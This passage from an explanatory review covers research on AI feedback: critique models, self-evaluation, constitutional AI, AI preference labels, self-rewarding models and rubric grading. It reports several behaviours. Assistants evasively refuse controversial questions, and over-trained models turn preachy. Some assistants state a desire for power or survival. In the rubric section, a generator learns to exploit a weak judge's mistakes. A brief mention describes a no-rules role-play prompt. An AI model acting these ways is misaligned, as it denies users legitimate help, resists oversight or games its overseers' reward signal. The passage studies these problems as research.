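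Saunders and colleagues wanted to use the gaps to "scope out" how well training on critiques would work, and their own attempt had mixed results. Choosing among four summaries by critique worked better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than choosing among four, though the data were noisy. The gains from choosing by critique also did not seem to grow with model size. Training optimizes against an evaluator much more strongly than choosing among eight answers does, so these results were a reason to doubt that critiques would make a robust reward.

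Saunders and colleagues also tested the version without a person on pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. This method rejected the summary whose critique the model rated as more helpful. More critiques made it more accurate, but it never matched the plain discriminator. They concluded that a simple form of debate would probably work less well on this task than ordinary human feedback, at least with their models.

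They saw "no strong reason" to think that critiques improving with model size was a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. But they believed that models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic work.

### July 2022: asking a model whether its own answer is true

All the discriminators so far had needed training. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could evaluate its own answers without such training. The model first answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it assigns to (A), which they call P(True).

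Kadavath and colleagues used four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia questions, guessing the missing last word of a passage, arithmetic, the math problems from Cobbe and colleagues, and writing short Python functions. In almost all cases, self-evaluation improved with model size. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True), its estimated probability of being right, above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Since larger models also write better answers, Kadavath and colleagues concluded that "verification has an advantage over generation". They expected models could use this ability to supervise themselves and each other.

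This evidence is weaker than it looks. Kadavath and colleagues compared accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions where the model had accepted its own answer. A model that merely recognized easy questions would also be more accurate on the answers it accepted. In another experiment in the paper, after training on trivia, the largest model estimated from the question alone whether it knew the answer. When a question it usually got right was compared with one it usually got wrong, it ranked the former higher 86% of the time.

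The scores also depended on how the researchers asked the question. With a fixed prompt, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was unreliable as a probability. On arithmetic, it exceeded 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Giving the model twenty examples from the same task made the probabilities much more accurate but improved the separation less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers, and less on math and code. In a related multiple-choice test, even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

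The most useful result for a forecaster came from having each model judge the others' answers. Larger models were better evaluators, and smaller models' answers were always easier to judge. A model's own answers were therefore harder for it to judge than a weaker model's.

### What a forecaster could have concluded

The evidence was strongest for critique models. They already helped people with summaries, and there was no evidence that the benefit was limited to that task. But no one had tried them on work that is difficult to check, such as long programs, and the flat discriminator-critique gap implied that a larger critic would still leave out some of the flaws it detected. Such a critic could still help a reviewer who would otherwise find even fewer, so the gap did not imply that critique models would fail. It also could not be used to predict when they would be good enough for code.

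A forecaster could reasonably have expected constitutional AI to work with the largest models of 2022 and fail with small ones, though without much confidence. Larger models were better at both of its steps. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, only the larger models benefited from rewriting their own answers. In the test by Askell and colleagues, models got better at picking the less harmful of two answers as their size increased, up to 52 billion parameters. Models without special training had also written helpful critiques, which suggested that written instructions might be enough. But the rewriting experiments concerned summaries, and it was unclear whether critiquing an answer before rewriting it was any better than rewriting it directly.

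It was harder to predict whether AI preference labels would work. The positive gap between discriminator and generator meant that a model could choose the better of two summaries more often than chance, so its choices contained a usable training signal. But the discriminators that did this had learned from about 31,000 human judgments of whether a summary was flawed, the kind of work that AI labels were supposed to replace. The evidence from models without such training was the 200 comparisons by Askell and colleagues and the P(True) scores. Neither result showed how a model's labels would compare with a contractor's.

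According to Kadavath and colleagues, a strong model would judge weaker chatbots more easily than chatbots as capable as itself. Preference models had succeeded on tasks with degrees of quality, which suggested that judges should compare two replies rather than declare one right or wrong. But P(True) had been tested on questions with checkable answers, and most requests to a chatbot have none. The scores also changed with the prompt, so two judges built from the same model might disagree.

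## When did constitutional AI become usable?

Constitutional AI became usable in December 2022, when Bai and colleagues used it to train an assistant with 52 billion parameters. They wanted to replace human labels for harmfulness partly because crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable question it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Written principles also let researchers change what they were training for without collecting new human labels.

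### From a harmful answer to a revised one

The method starts with an assistant that was trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to be harmless, so it complies with most requests. In the first stage, this assistant writes better answers for a new model to imitate. Bai and colleagues illustrate this stage with a user who wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi.

1. **Answer.** The assistant agrees to help and recommends an app (an invented one, for the example).
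2. **Critique.** The researchers instruct the assistant to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. **Revision.** The researchers instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers pair the original question with the revised answer, leave out everything in between, and train a fresh language model on many such pairs.

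The assistant's answer to each question went through four rounds of critique and revision. For each round, the researchers randomly drew one of 16 principles, each made up of a critique instruction and a revision instruction. Many principles concern harm in general, while others are specific, such as whether an answer is suitable for young children. The assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers also showed it a few worked examples.

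Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the questions in earlier attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers also trained it on the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

In the second stage, a model compares answers instead of rewriting them. The newly trained model answers each of the 182,831 provocative questions twice. A judge then receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 comparison principles, again drawn at random. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge is a plain language model with no training as an assistant or evaluator, though its prompt contains some examples of the task.

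This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single preference model on both. From there the procedure was the same as with human feedback.

Bai and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the judge assigned to (A) and (B), and trained the preference model to reproduce them. If the judge gave (A) 70%, the target was 0.7. These soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, which would round 0.7 up to 1. The researchers suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated.

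They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before choosing, which is called chain of thought. The helpful assistant served as the judge because it usually reasoned better in writing than the plain model. But the judge typically named its preferred answer in the reasoning, so its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 40% and 60%, so that a 99% preference became 60%. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

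The formula for preference models explains why such a narrow range is useful. To match a label that gives answer *a* a probability *P* of being better, the preference model must score it higher than answer *b* by

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A 99% label requires the preferred response to score 4.6 points higher than the other, while a 60% label requires only 0.4 points. Clamping therefore preserves the judge's choice but prevents an overconfident label from pushing the two scores far apart.

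### How good was the judge?

To justify the method, Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could recognize the better of two answers. By then the best models chose correctly in well over 90% of the 221 comparisons from Anthropic's 2021 study, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Most of these tested subtle kinds of harm, and in some the correct choice was a harmless and helpful reply rather than an evasive one.

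Accuracy on the full set of 438 comparisons rose with model size. Chain of thought improved it significantly for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the judges' accuracy was approaching that of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but was still lower. The researchers expected from the trend that larger models would be competitive.

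Two smaller tests used conversations that crowdworkers had already rated. One tested whether models could classify the assistant's behavior in 254 conversations as harmful or ethical. The other tested whether they could sort 287 harmful conversations into nine categories. Bai and colleagues concluded that using AI to identify harmful behavior should become increasingly practical as models improve.

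### The trained assistant did better than the test suggested

Crowdworkers then held conversations with the finished assistants and chose between two models' replies at each step. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 versions of the models. They rated the models trained on AI feedback as significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, without a great loss of helpfulness. The first stage alone produced a model that was less harmful than the purely helpful assistant but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

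A judge that still trailed the human-trained preference models therefore produced a better assistant than they did, partly because the final test favored that assistant. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers simply to choose the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasion. In the final test, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The human-labeled model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the model was becoming more evasive. They compared sample answers from the two kinds of model and found them similarly harmless, but the AI-labeled model's were much less evasive. The result suggests that AI labels were at least as good as the human labels Anthropic had, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten human labels collected under the new instructions.

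Averaging may explain why the judge's mistakes did so little damage. This is an inference from how preference models learn; Bai and colleagues did not test it. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 70% of pairs of a certain kind, and its mistakes are unrelated to each other. A preference model that sees many such pairs cannot match each label separately, so it learns the overall tendency. By the formula above, it scores the better answer about 0.85 points higher, so it ranks the two correctly every time even though 30% of the labels were wrong. This doesn't take an enormous number of pairs, since the majority of just 25 such labels favors the better answer about 98% of the time.

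If this is right, the test of 438 comparisons put the judge at a disadvantage, because it compared the judge's individual verdicts with preference models that had already averaged a very large number of human labels. Training a small preference model on the judge's labels and testing that model would have given a better forecast. The test also covered helpfulness and honesty, which the judge did not have to label, and many of the comparisons were deliberately subtle.

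However, averaging helps human labels just as much, so it can explain why a weaker judge lost little but not why the assistant trained with it did better. Averaging also works only for mistakes that vary from one comparison to the next. Choosing principles at random probably helped here, because a mistake caused by the wording of one principle would not recur under the other 15. Bai and colleagues found that using all 16 made the preference model notably more robust than using one.

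Chain of thought clearly made the larger judges more accurate on the test, but the assistant trained on chain-of-thought labels was only slightly more harmless, and slightly less helpful, than the one trained on labels made without it. Clamping may have discarded some of the advantage.

The plain judge was good enough, so constitutional AI might have worked a few months before December 2022, but probably not several years before. Anthropic already had a 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021. But the method also needed a helpful assistant to write the revisions. Anthropic didn't train one until 2022, and it had also improved its underlying models since December 2021.

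### The critiques were often wrong

Self-criticism contributed surprisingly little to constitutional AI, although the name is often associated with a model that criticizes itself. Bai and colleagues read critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that some were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique correctly identifies a problem with the model's advice, and the first revision suggests food banks and assistance programs instead. The fourth critique is that a frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggests that a child is asking.

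The revisions were nonetheless usually less harmful than the original answers. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made minor changes. Harmlessness scores from a preference model trained on human labels rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers treat the gains cautiously because such scores become less reliable at high values.

They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models produced more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first, while for large models the critique made almost no difference. This is nearly the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found with summaries, where small models gained little from critiques and large ones gained more. The tasks may account for the difference. The revision instruction is already to remove anything toxic, dangerous or illegal, and a large model may need no further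 hint to find it. A flaw in a summary is specific to the text, so someone has to point it out. The constitutional AI researchers kept critiques in their main experiments mostly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

Constitutional AI required a model that could rewrite an obviously harmful answer and somewhat reliably pick the less harmful of two answers. Its success is therefore weak evidence that models could write accurate critiques in 2022.

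### What too much training did

A model that could judge pairs of answers somewhat reliably was good enough for a moderate amount of training, but not for an unlimited amount. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models became too harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added the same comforting phrases to almost every answer. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one model condemned them at length, then offered emotional support and told the user they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

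This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. The less harmful answer in a pair may often have contained condemnation or comfort, so the preference model rewarded both, and the generator learned to include them regardless of the question. Averaging cannot correct a preference that the judge shows consistently. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage choosing preachy or overly reactive answers, and this seemed to help. The fix required editing only a few sentences, but someone first had to read the outputs and notice the problem.

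### Larger judges and vaguer principles

A follow-up study at Anthropic comes close to testing the 2022 forecast about larger judges. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained preference models with 175 billion parameters. They targeted statements that ordinary human feedback had not prevented, such as an assistant's stated desire for power or survival. They wrote four principles for each of five such traits and had a plain language model compare pairs of answers. They then trained a preference model on the results. On questions about these traits, this preference model picked the harmless answer significantly more often than those trained on human labels or on labels from ordinary constitutional AI.

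In a second experiment, the only criterion in the principles was what is best for humanity. The new preference model was slightly worse at discouraging the specific traits, but it detected ordinary harmfulness better than the preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This fits the forecast, although the result is for a preference model trained on the judge's labels, not for the judge itself. Crowdworkers also found an assistant trained on the general principle almost as harmless as one trained with standard constitutional AI.

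Model size mattered more here. Kundu and colleagues report that models' ability to recognize some of the subtler traits, such as a desire to keep one's options open, did not improve smoothly with size. They compare the pattern to grokking, in which a model abruptly begins to generalize. The largest models were the ones that could generalize from the single broad principle. The model size needed for constitutional AI therefore seems to depend on how much the constitution leaves the model to interpret.

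### Can a small model do it?

Several researchers have since tried constitutional AI on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the method needed about 52 billion parameters, these attempts should have failed. The results are mixed, and every attempt left out part of the original procedure.

The most successful attempt is Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), which used the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. An instruction-following version of the model criticized and revised its own answers. The researchers used no judge and assumed that every revision was better than the original answer. In a very small test of ten harmful prompts, the trained model avoided undesirable content every time, compared with five times for a similar model trained without the constitutional data. When a prompt told the models to play a character without any rules, the trained model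 avoided such content five times and the other model once. The trained model was not clearly less helpful, but learning from a strong chat model's revisions may have made it more helpful regardless of the constitution. Hugging Face noted that self-critique sometimes missed harmful content, and that small models in particular needed careful prompts, worked examples or a clean-up of their output.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, followed the original procedure more closely with Meta's Llama 3 8B. The model wrote its own revisions and was then trained on about 5,000 comparisons between pairs of its answers. Zhang used direct preference optimization, which trains the generator on the comparisons without a separate preference model. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell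 from 6.05 to 5.46. It fell by 0.2 in the first turn and by a full point in the second.

The trained model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model's output degenerates after it trains on model-generated text. In one case it kept wishing the user a great day, with a smiling emoticon each time. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions used as training data, and concluded that self-improvement is an emergent ability that appears only in larger models. The experiment tested only one size of model, so it cannot establish that the ability depends on size. It also used different data and a different training algorithm from the 2022 study, so the contrast with the 52-billion-parameter model could have causes other than size.

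Zhang's follow-up suggests that the problem was more specific. In the course project *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off fragments from the revisions and the later pairs of answers, without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training on the cleaned data was stable and showed none of the usual signs of collapse, though Zhang had not yet measured the finished model's safety or helpfulness. If the result holds, an 8-billion-parameter model can learn from constitutional data even though it cannot be relied on to write that data cleanly.

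Both of Zhang's experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is more capable than Llama, to compare the answers. They therefore don't show whether a small model can judge answers, which is what the 438-question test measured.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested whether small models notice harm in their own answers. They disabled four models' tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from self-critique. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticized its answers and rewrote them, without further training. The two models based on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice anything wrong, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

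Yet all four did fairly well on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of recognizing harm. This resembles the discriminator-critique gap, since Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 could identify harm among given options but often did not mention it in an open-ended critique. The multiple-choice scores were also a poor predictor of which models would succeed. The Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced harm the most, but it scored lowest of the four in six of SafetyBench's seven categories. The models were about the same size, so size cannot explain the differences. Disabling refusals may explain some of them, because it lowered scores on other tests more for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 than for the Llama models.

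Revising an answer well does not guarantee that training will work either. In a four-week course project in 2024, Aleksandr Eliseev wrote a constitution that reduced flattery and undue agreement in a compressed version of Mistral 7B by about 26.5%, but both became more common than before after he fine-tuned models with the method. By contrast, *Reflect* (2026) found that criticizing and revising answers under a constitution helped all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The smallest improved the most, perhaps because it had more violations to correct.

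These results don't establish a minimum model size. Small models can often revise harmful answers, but the data they produce is messier, and success varies between models of the same size. In these attempts to train small open models, the comparisons came from a stronger judge or from the assumption that revisions are better, so the second stage remains untested with a small judge. Parameter counts from different years are also hard to compare, so a success with 7 billion parameters in 2024 does not mean that a model of that size could have done the same in 2022. Hugging Face chose Mistral 7B partly because it outperformed much larger models on various benchmarks.

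### Constitutions in current training

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with constitutional AI since 2023, but the constitution has changed greatly. The original had 16 short principles for each stage of training. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word pieces that a model reads), according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Some firm rules remain, including a ban on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

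An earlier version was in use before the publication. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, as Willison recounts.

Anthropic says it now uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes responses that fit the constitution's values and ranks possible responses against it, which correspond roughly to the two stages of the 2022 method. Claude also generates material that helps it learn the constitution, and conversations in which the constitution might be relevant. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes about the resulting models, for how it evaluates them. Since AI rankings are now only one of several kinds of training data, good behavior in a current Claude model is not evidence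 that the rankings alone are accurate.

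## When could AI preference labels replace human ones?

AI preference labels could replace human ones for short summaries by September 2023, and for ordinary conversation by that December. Lee and colleagues first published a comparison in which human raters liked summaries from models trained on the two kinds of labels about equally, then added similar results for conversation in a revision. Unlike the work on constitutional AI, their comparison changed only the source of the labels. They also tried judges of three sizes, which gives some idea of how good a judge had to be.

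### From a prompt to a reward

The method needs no constitution, only a prompt that describes the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, it works as follows.

1. The judge receives the post, two summaries and a description of the job. The shortest description simply asks which summary is better. A longer one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like instructions for human raters.
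2. The judge explains in writing which summary is better, and the researchers add the explanation to the prompt.
3. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", and the researchers record how probable the judge considers "1" and "2" as the next word.
4. They repeat this with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.
5. A preference model trains on the averaged probabilities, and its scores become the reward for the generator.

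The fourth step corrects for position, since judges often favor an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge leans toward whichever summary comes second. It gives summary A 90% when A is second, but only 30% when A is first. Averaging the two cancels the effect of position and leaves a weak preference for A, at 60%.

The preference model has a weakness of its own. It learns from answers that the generator wrote before training, and as training changes the generator, its new answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a direct version, which has no preference model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities,

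$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that is torn equally between 6 and 8 gives a 7. This version may reward different answers, because ratings and comparisons often conflict. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of cases, for people and models alike.

### AI labels against human labels

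The study used three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The generator was the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, and the judge was the largest, PaLM 2 L. For each task, the researchers trained one generator on the judge's labels and another on existing human labels. They compared both with a supervised baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. Three people rated each set of answers.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
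|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often raters preferred the model to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: how often raters preferred the model to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful conversation. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. That model's advantage in harmlessness was significant, but the harmlessness measure doesn't include whether an answer is useful.

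Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters compared with 132, and people tend to prefer longer ones. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the win rates against the baseline fell to 61% for the model trained on human labels and 59% for the one trained on AI labels. Training therefore helped less than the table suggests, but the two kinds of labels remained about equal. On a fourth dataset, neither kind produced a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

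The researchers estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human one. Combining both kinds of labels worked no better than using human labels alone.

### How good did the judge have to be?

Lee and colleagues measured how often judges of each size chose the summary that a person had preferred. They trained generators on labels from the largest and the smallest judge.

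| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Chose the same position in both orders | Trained generator's win rate against the baseline | The same, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | – | – |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 71% | 59% |

Larger judges agreed with people much more often, and the order of the responses affected their choices less. Even the largest, PaLM 2 L, may have agreed with the human labelers less often than another person would. Its agreement rate seems higher than the 73–77% at which human labelers agree with each other on this dataset, but the researchers tested the judges only on pairs where the labeler had been highly confident, and people probably agree more often on such clear cases.

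The smallest judge fell short, but its labels trained a generator almost as well. The difference between 68% and 71% was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after the correction for length. We would expect a result like this if a preference model averages out a judge's scattered mistakes, as it may have done in constitutional AI. There is a little evidence for such averaging here. The preference model trained on the smallest judge's labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, more than the judge itself did. However, the one trained on the largest judge's labels agreed 74.2% of the time, less than its judge. The judges and preference models were also tested on different pairs, so these figures don't settle whether the averaging occurred.

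A preference model's agreement with people did not reliably predict how good the resulting generator would be. On all three tasks, preference models trained on human labels agreed with people more often than those trained on AI labels, but the resulting generators were no better. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues labeled the same summaries with two prompts. The more detailed prompt, which also asked for reasoning, produced labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% compared with 76.1%), and raters preferred the resulting generator 59% of the time. Yet the preference model trained on those labels agreed with people less often (74.2% compared with 77.9%), so choosing the more accurate preference model would have meant choosing the worse generator.

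### When a model labels its own answers

The experiments with the smallest judge provide the most direct evidence on the generation-evaluation gap. PaLM 2 L is much stronger than PaLM 2 XS and may prefer better summaries simply because it understands the posts better, so an improvement from its labels would not show that judging is easier than writing. Better understanding is a much less plausible explanation when the judge is no larger than the generator.

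For summaries, though, the judge may have been better at writing them than the generator was. The generator was a version of PaLM 2 XS trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, while the judge was a general instruction-following version.

The cleanest case is helpful conversation with the direct version, where exactly the same model wrote and scored the answers. Raters preferred the trained model to the version before training 66% of the time. The model had some outside help, because the researchers chose the final version of each generator from four candidates by having an off-the-shelf model compare their answers with the baseline's and by reading a dozen examples. But the reward came from the model's own scores. This is good evidence for a positive gap on this task, though the 66% doesn't measure the gap's size, because training can also change features such as length and format.

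The direct version also did well on summaries. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, it produced a generator that beat the baseline 74% of the time. Raters preferred this generator to the one trained on the same judge's comparisons 60% of the time. A generator trained on human labels beat the same baseline 73% of the time. PaLM 2 XS, the smallest judge, may therefore have been good enough to replace human labels too, although raters did not compare its generator with the one trained on human labels.

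This suggests that AI labels could have worked before September 2023, but it is hard to say how much earlier. Lee and colleagues identify the judges by name, not parameter count, so we cannot compare their sizes with that of constitutional AI's 52-billion-parameter judge. The smallest judge was also a 2023 model, and probably better than a 2021 model of the same size.

### Was the judge just a better teacher?

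The main objection to AI feedback is that much of its apparent benefit may come from using a weak model to write the training examples and a strong one as the judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that developers of open models often trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from GPT-4. The second stage helped, but perhaps only because the first had not used GPT-4.

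To test this, the researchers took several open models and a fixed set of prompts, and trained the models in different ways.

- Some models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- Others imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the rest.
- A third group imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and received no preference labels.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. This favored the models trained on AI feedback, because GPT-4 had also supplied their training labels, using the same prompt.

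Preference labels often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But simply imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

A simulation suggests why. It ranks 100 possible answers by quality, with a teacher whose answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers cluster around the 40th. Training on preference labels for the student's own answers improves the student, but less than training it to copy the teacher, because the student produces few good answers to reinforce, a limit that also applies to best-of-N.

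Sharma and colleagues also question the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A language model, however, can write an answer quickly, and may need more computation to compare two because it has to read both. Sharma and colleagues add that models are often better at answering than at judging, the reverse of the 2018 assumption.

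Pairing each teacher answer with a student answer for labeling weakens the result a little. When GPT-4 was the teacher, its answer was probably better in most pairs, so the labels mostly trained the student to imitate GPT-4, which it had already learned to do. Still, the researchers chose these pairs because they worked better than pairs of the student's own answers.

The objection applies to Lee and colleagues' main experiment. They did not report results from training PaLM 2 XS to imitate summaries written by PaLM 2 L, which might have worked as well as using the labels. If so, AI labels would still have matched human ones, but this would be weaker evidence of a gap between judging and writing. The objection does not apply to the model that rated its own conversation, because it had no stronger teacher to imitate.

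Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to work if the labels are accurate and the pairs include enough good answers. They also warn against extending their result to human feedback, since people who write examples in bulk may not write very good ones. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues that on some tasks the most capable models do not give significantly better feedback than weaker ones. This only partly answers Sharma and colleagues, because the paper's weak judge first learns from labeled data.

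### Self-rewarding models

A model that improves by judging its own answers might also become a better judge, which would let it repeat the process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. It trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the improved model.

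| | After the human data | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of two answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model's answers and judgments both improved in cycles where it trained only on its own scores. However, a separate chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training. But the answers became more than twice as long, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the higher win rate. Later versions also did better in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though the researchers did the rating themselves.

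Most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings. Before training on any scoring examples, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on examples selected because their scores matched human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and two cycles of self-training added only three points. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more. With a different five-point scale, the untrained judge agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time, far below chance, presumably because it often gave both answers the same score.

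The method improved writing and role-play more than math and reasoning. This could be because the training prompts contained little math, or because the model could not recognize a correct solution it was unable to write. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tried to address the weakness by having the model judge each solution step separately. Yuan and colleagues ran only the two cycles and expected the improvement to eventually level off.

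### Grading against a rubric

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has a judge score answers during training, as in the direct version, but against a list of criteria. In math and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right and supply the reward. A medical explanation or a research report has no such check, so researchers write a rubric for each prompt, or have a model write one. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets. In the simplest case, if criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

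$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets rubric criteria worth 7 points out of 10 gets a reward of 0.7. Some projects combine rubric rewards with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric supplies half of the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

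The technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that developers of large models use such criteria too, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubrics and a model that generates rewards for tasks that are hard to check. For chat and role-play data, GLM-5's developers defined criteria such as creativity and consistency over long conversations. But such reports often describe the practice only partly, so it is hard to tell how much the rubrics contribute.

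Smaller published experiments show both gains and failures. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria for following complex instructions. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. The judge cost about $12. A check with a different judge also showed a gain, but the result was inconclusive.

#### Mistakes by the judge

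A rising score can mean that answers are improving or that the generator is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. At Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judges' decisions. Of the criteria that the generator had newly learned to satisfy according to its judge, the researchers counted how many all three models rejected.

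| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | Medical 82.9%, science 75.8% | Medical 92.1%, science 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

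The panel rejected 15–28% of the strong judge's new credits, although the two had agreed on 92% of criteria before training. These figures are compatible because the 92% includes the many criteria that both marked as unmet. If a judge gives credit on 30% of criteria, and mistaken credits make up 5% of all its verdicts, then a sixth of its credits are wrong. But with the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose as the generator learned to write responses that the judge wrongly credited. A judge's accuracy before training can therefore overstate its accuracy during training.

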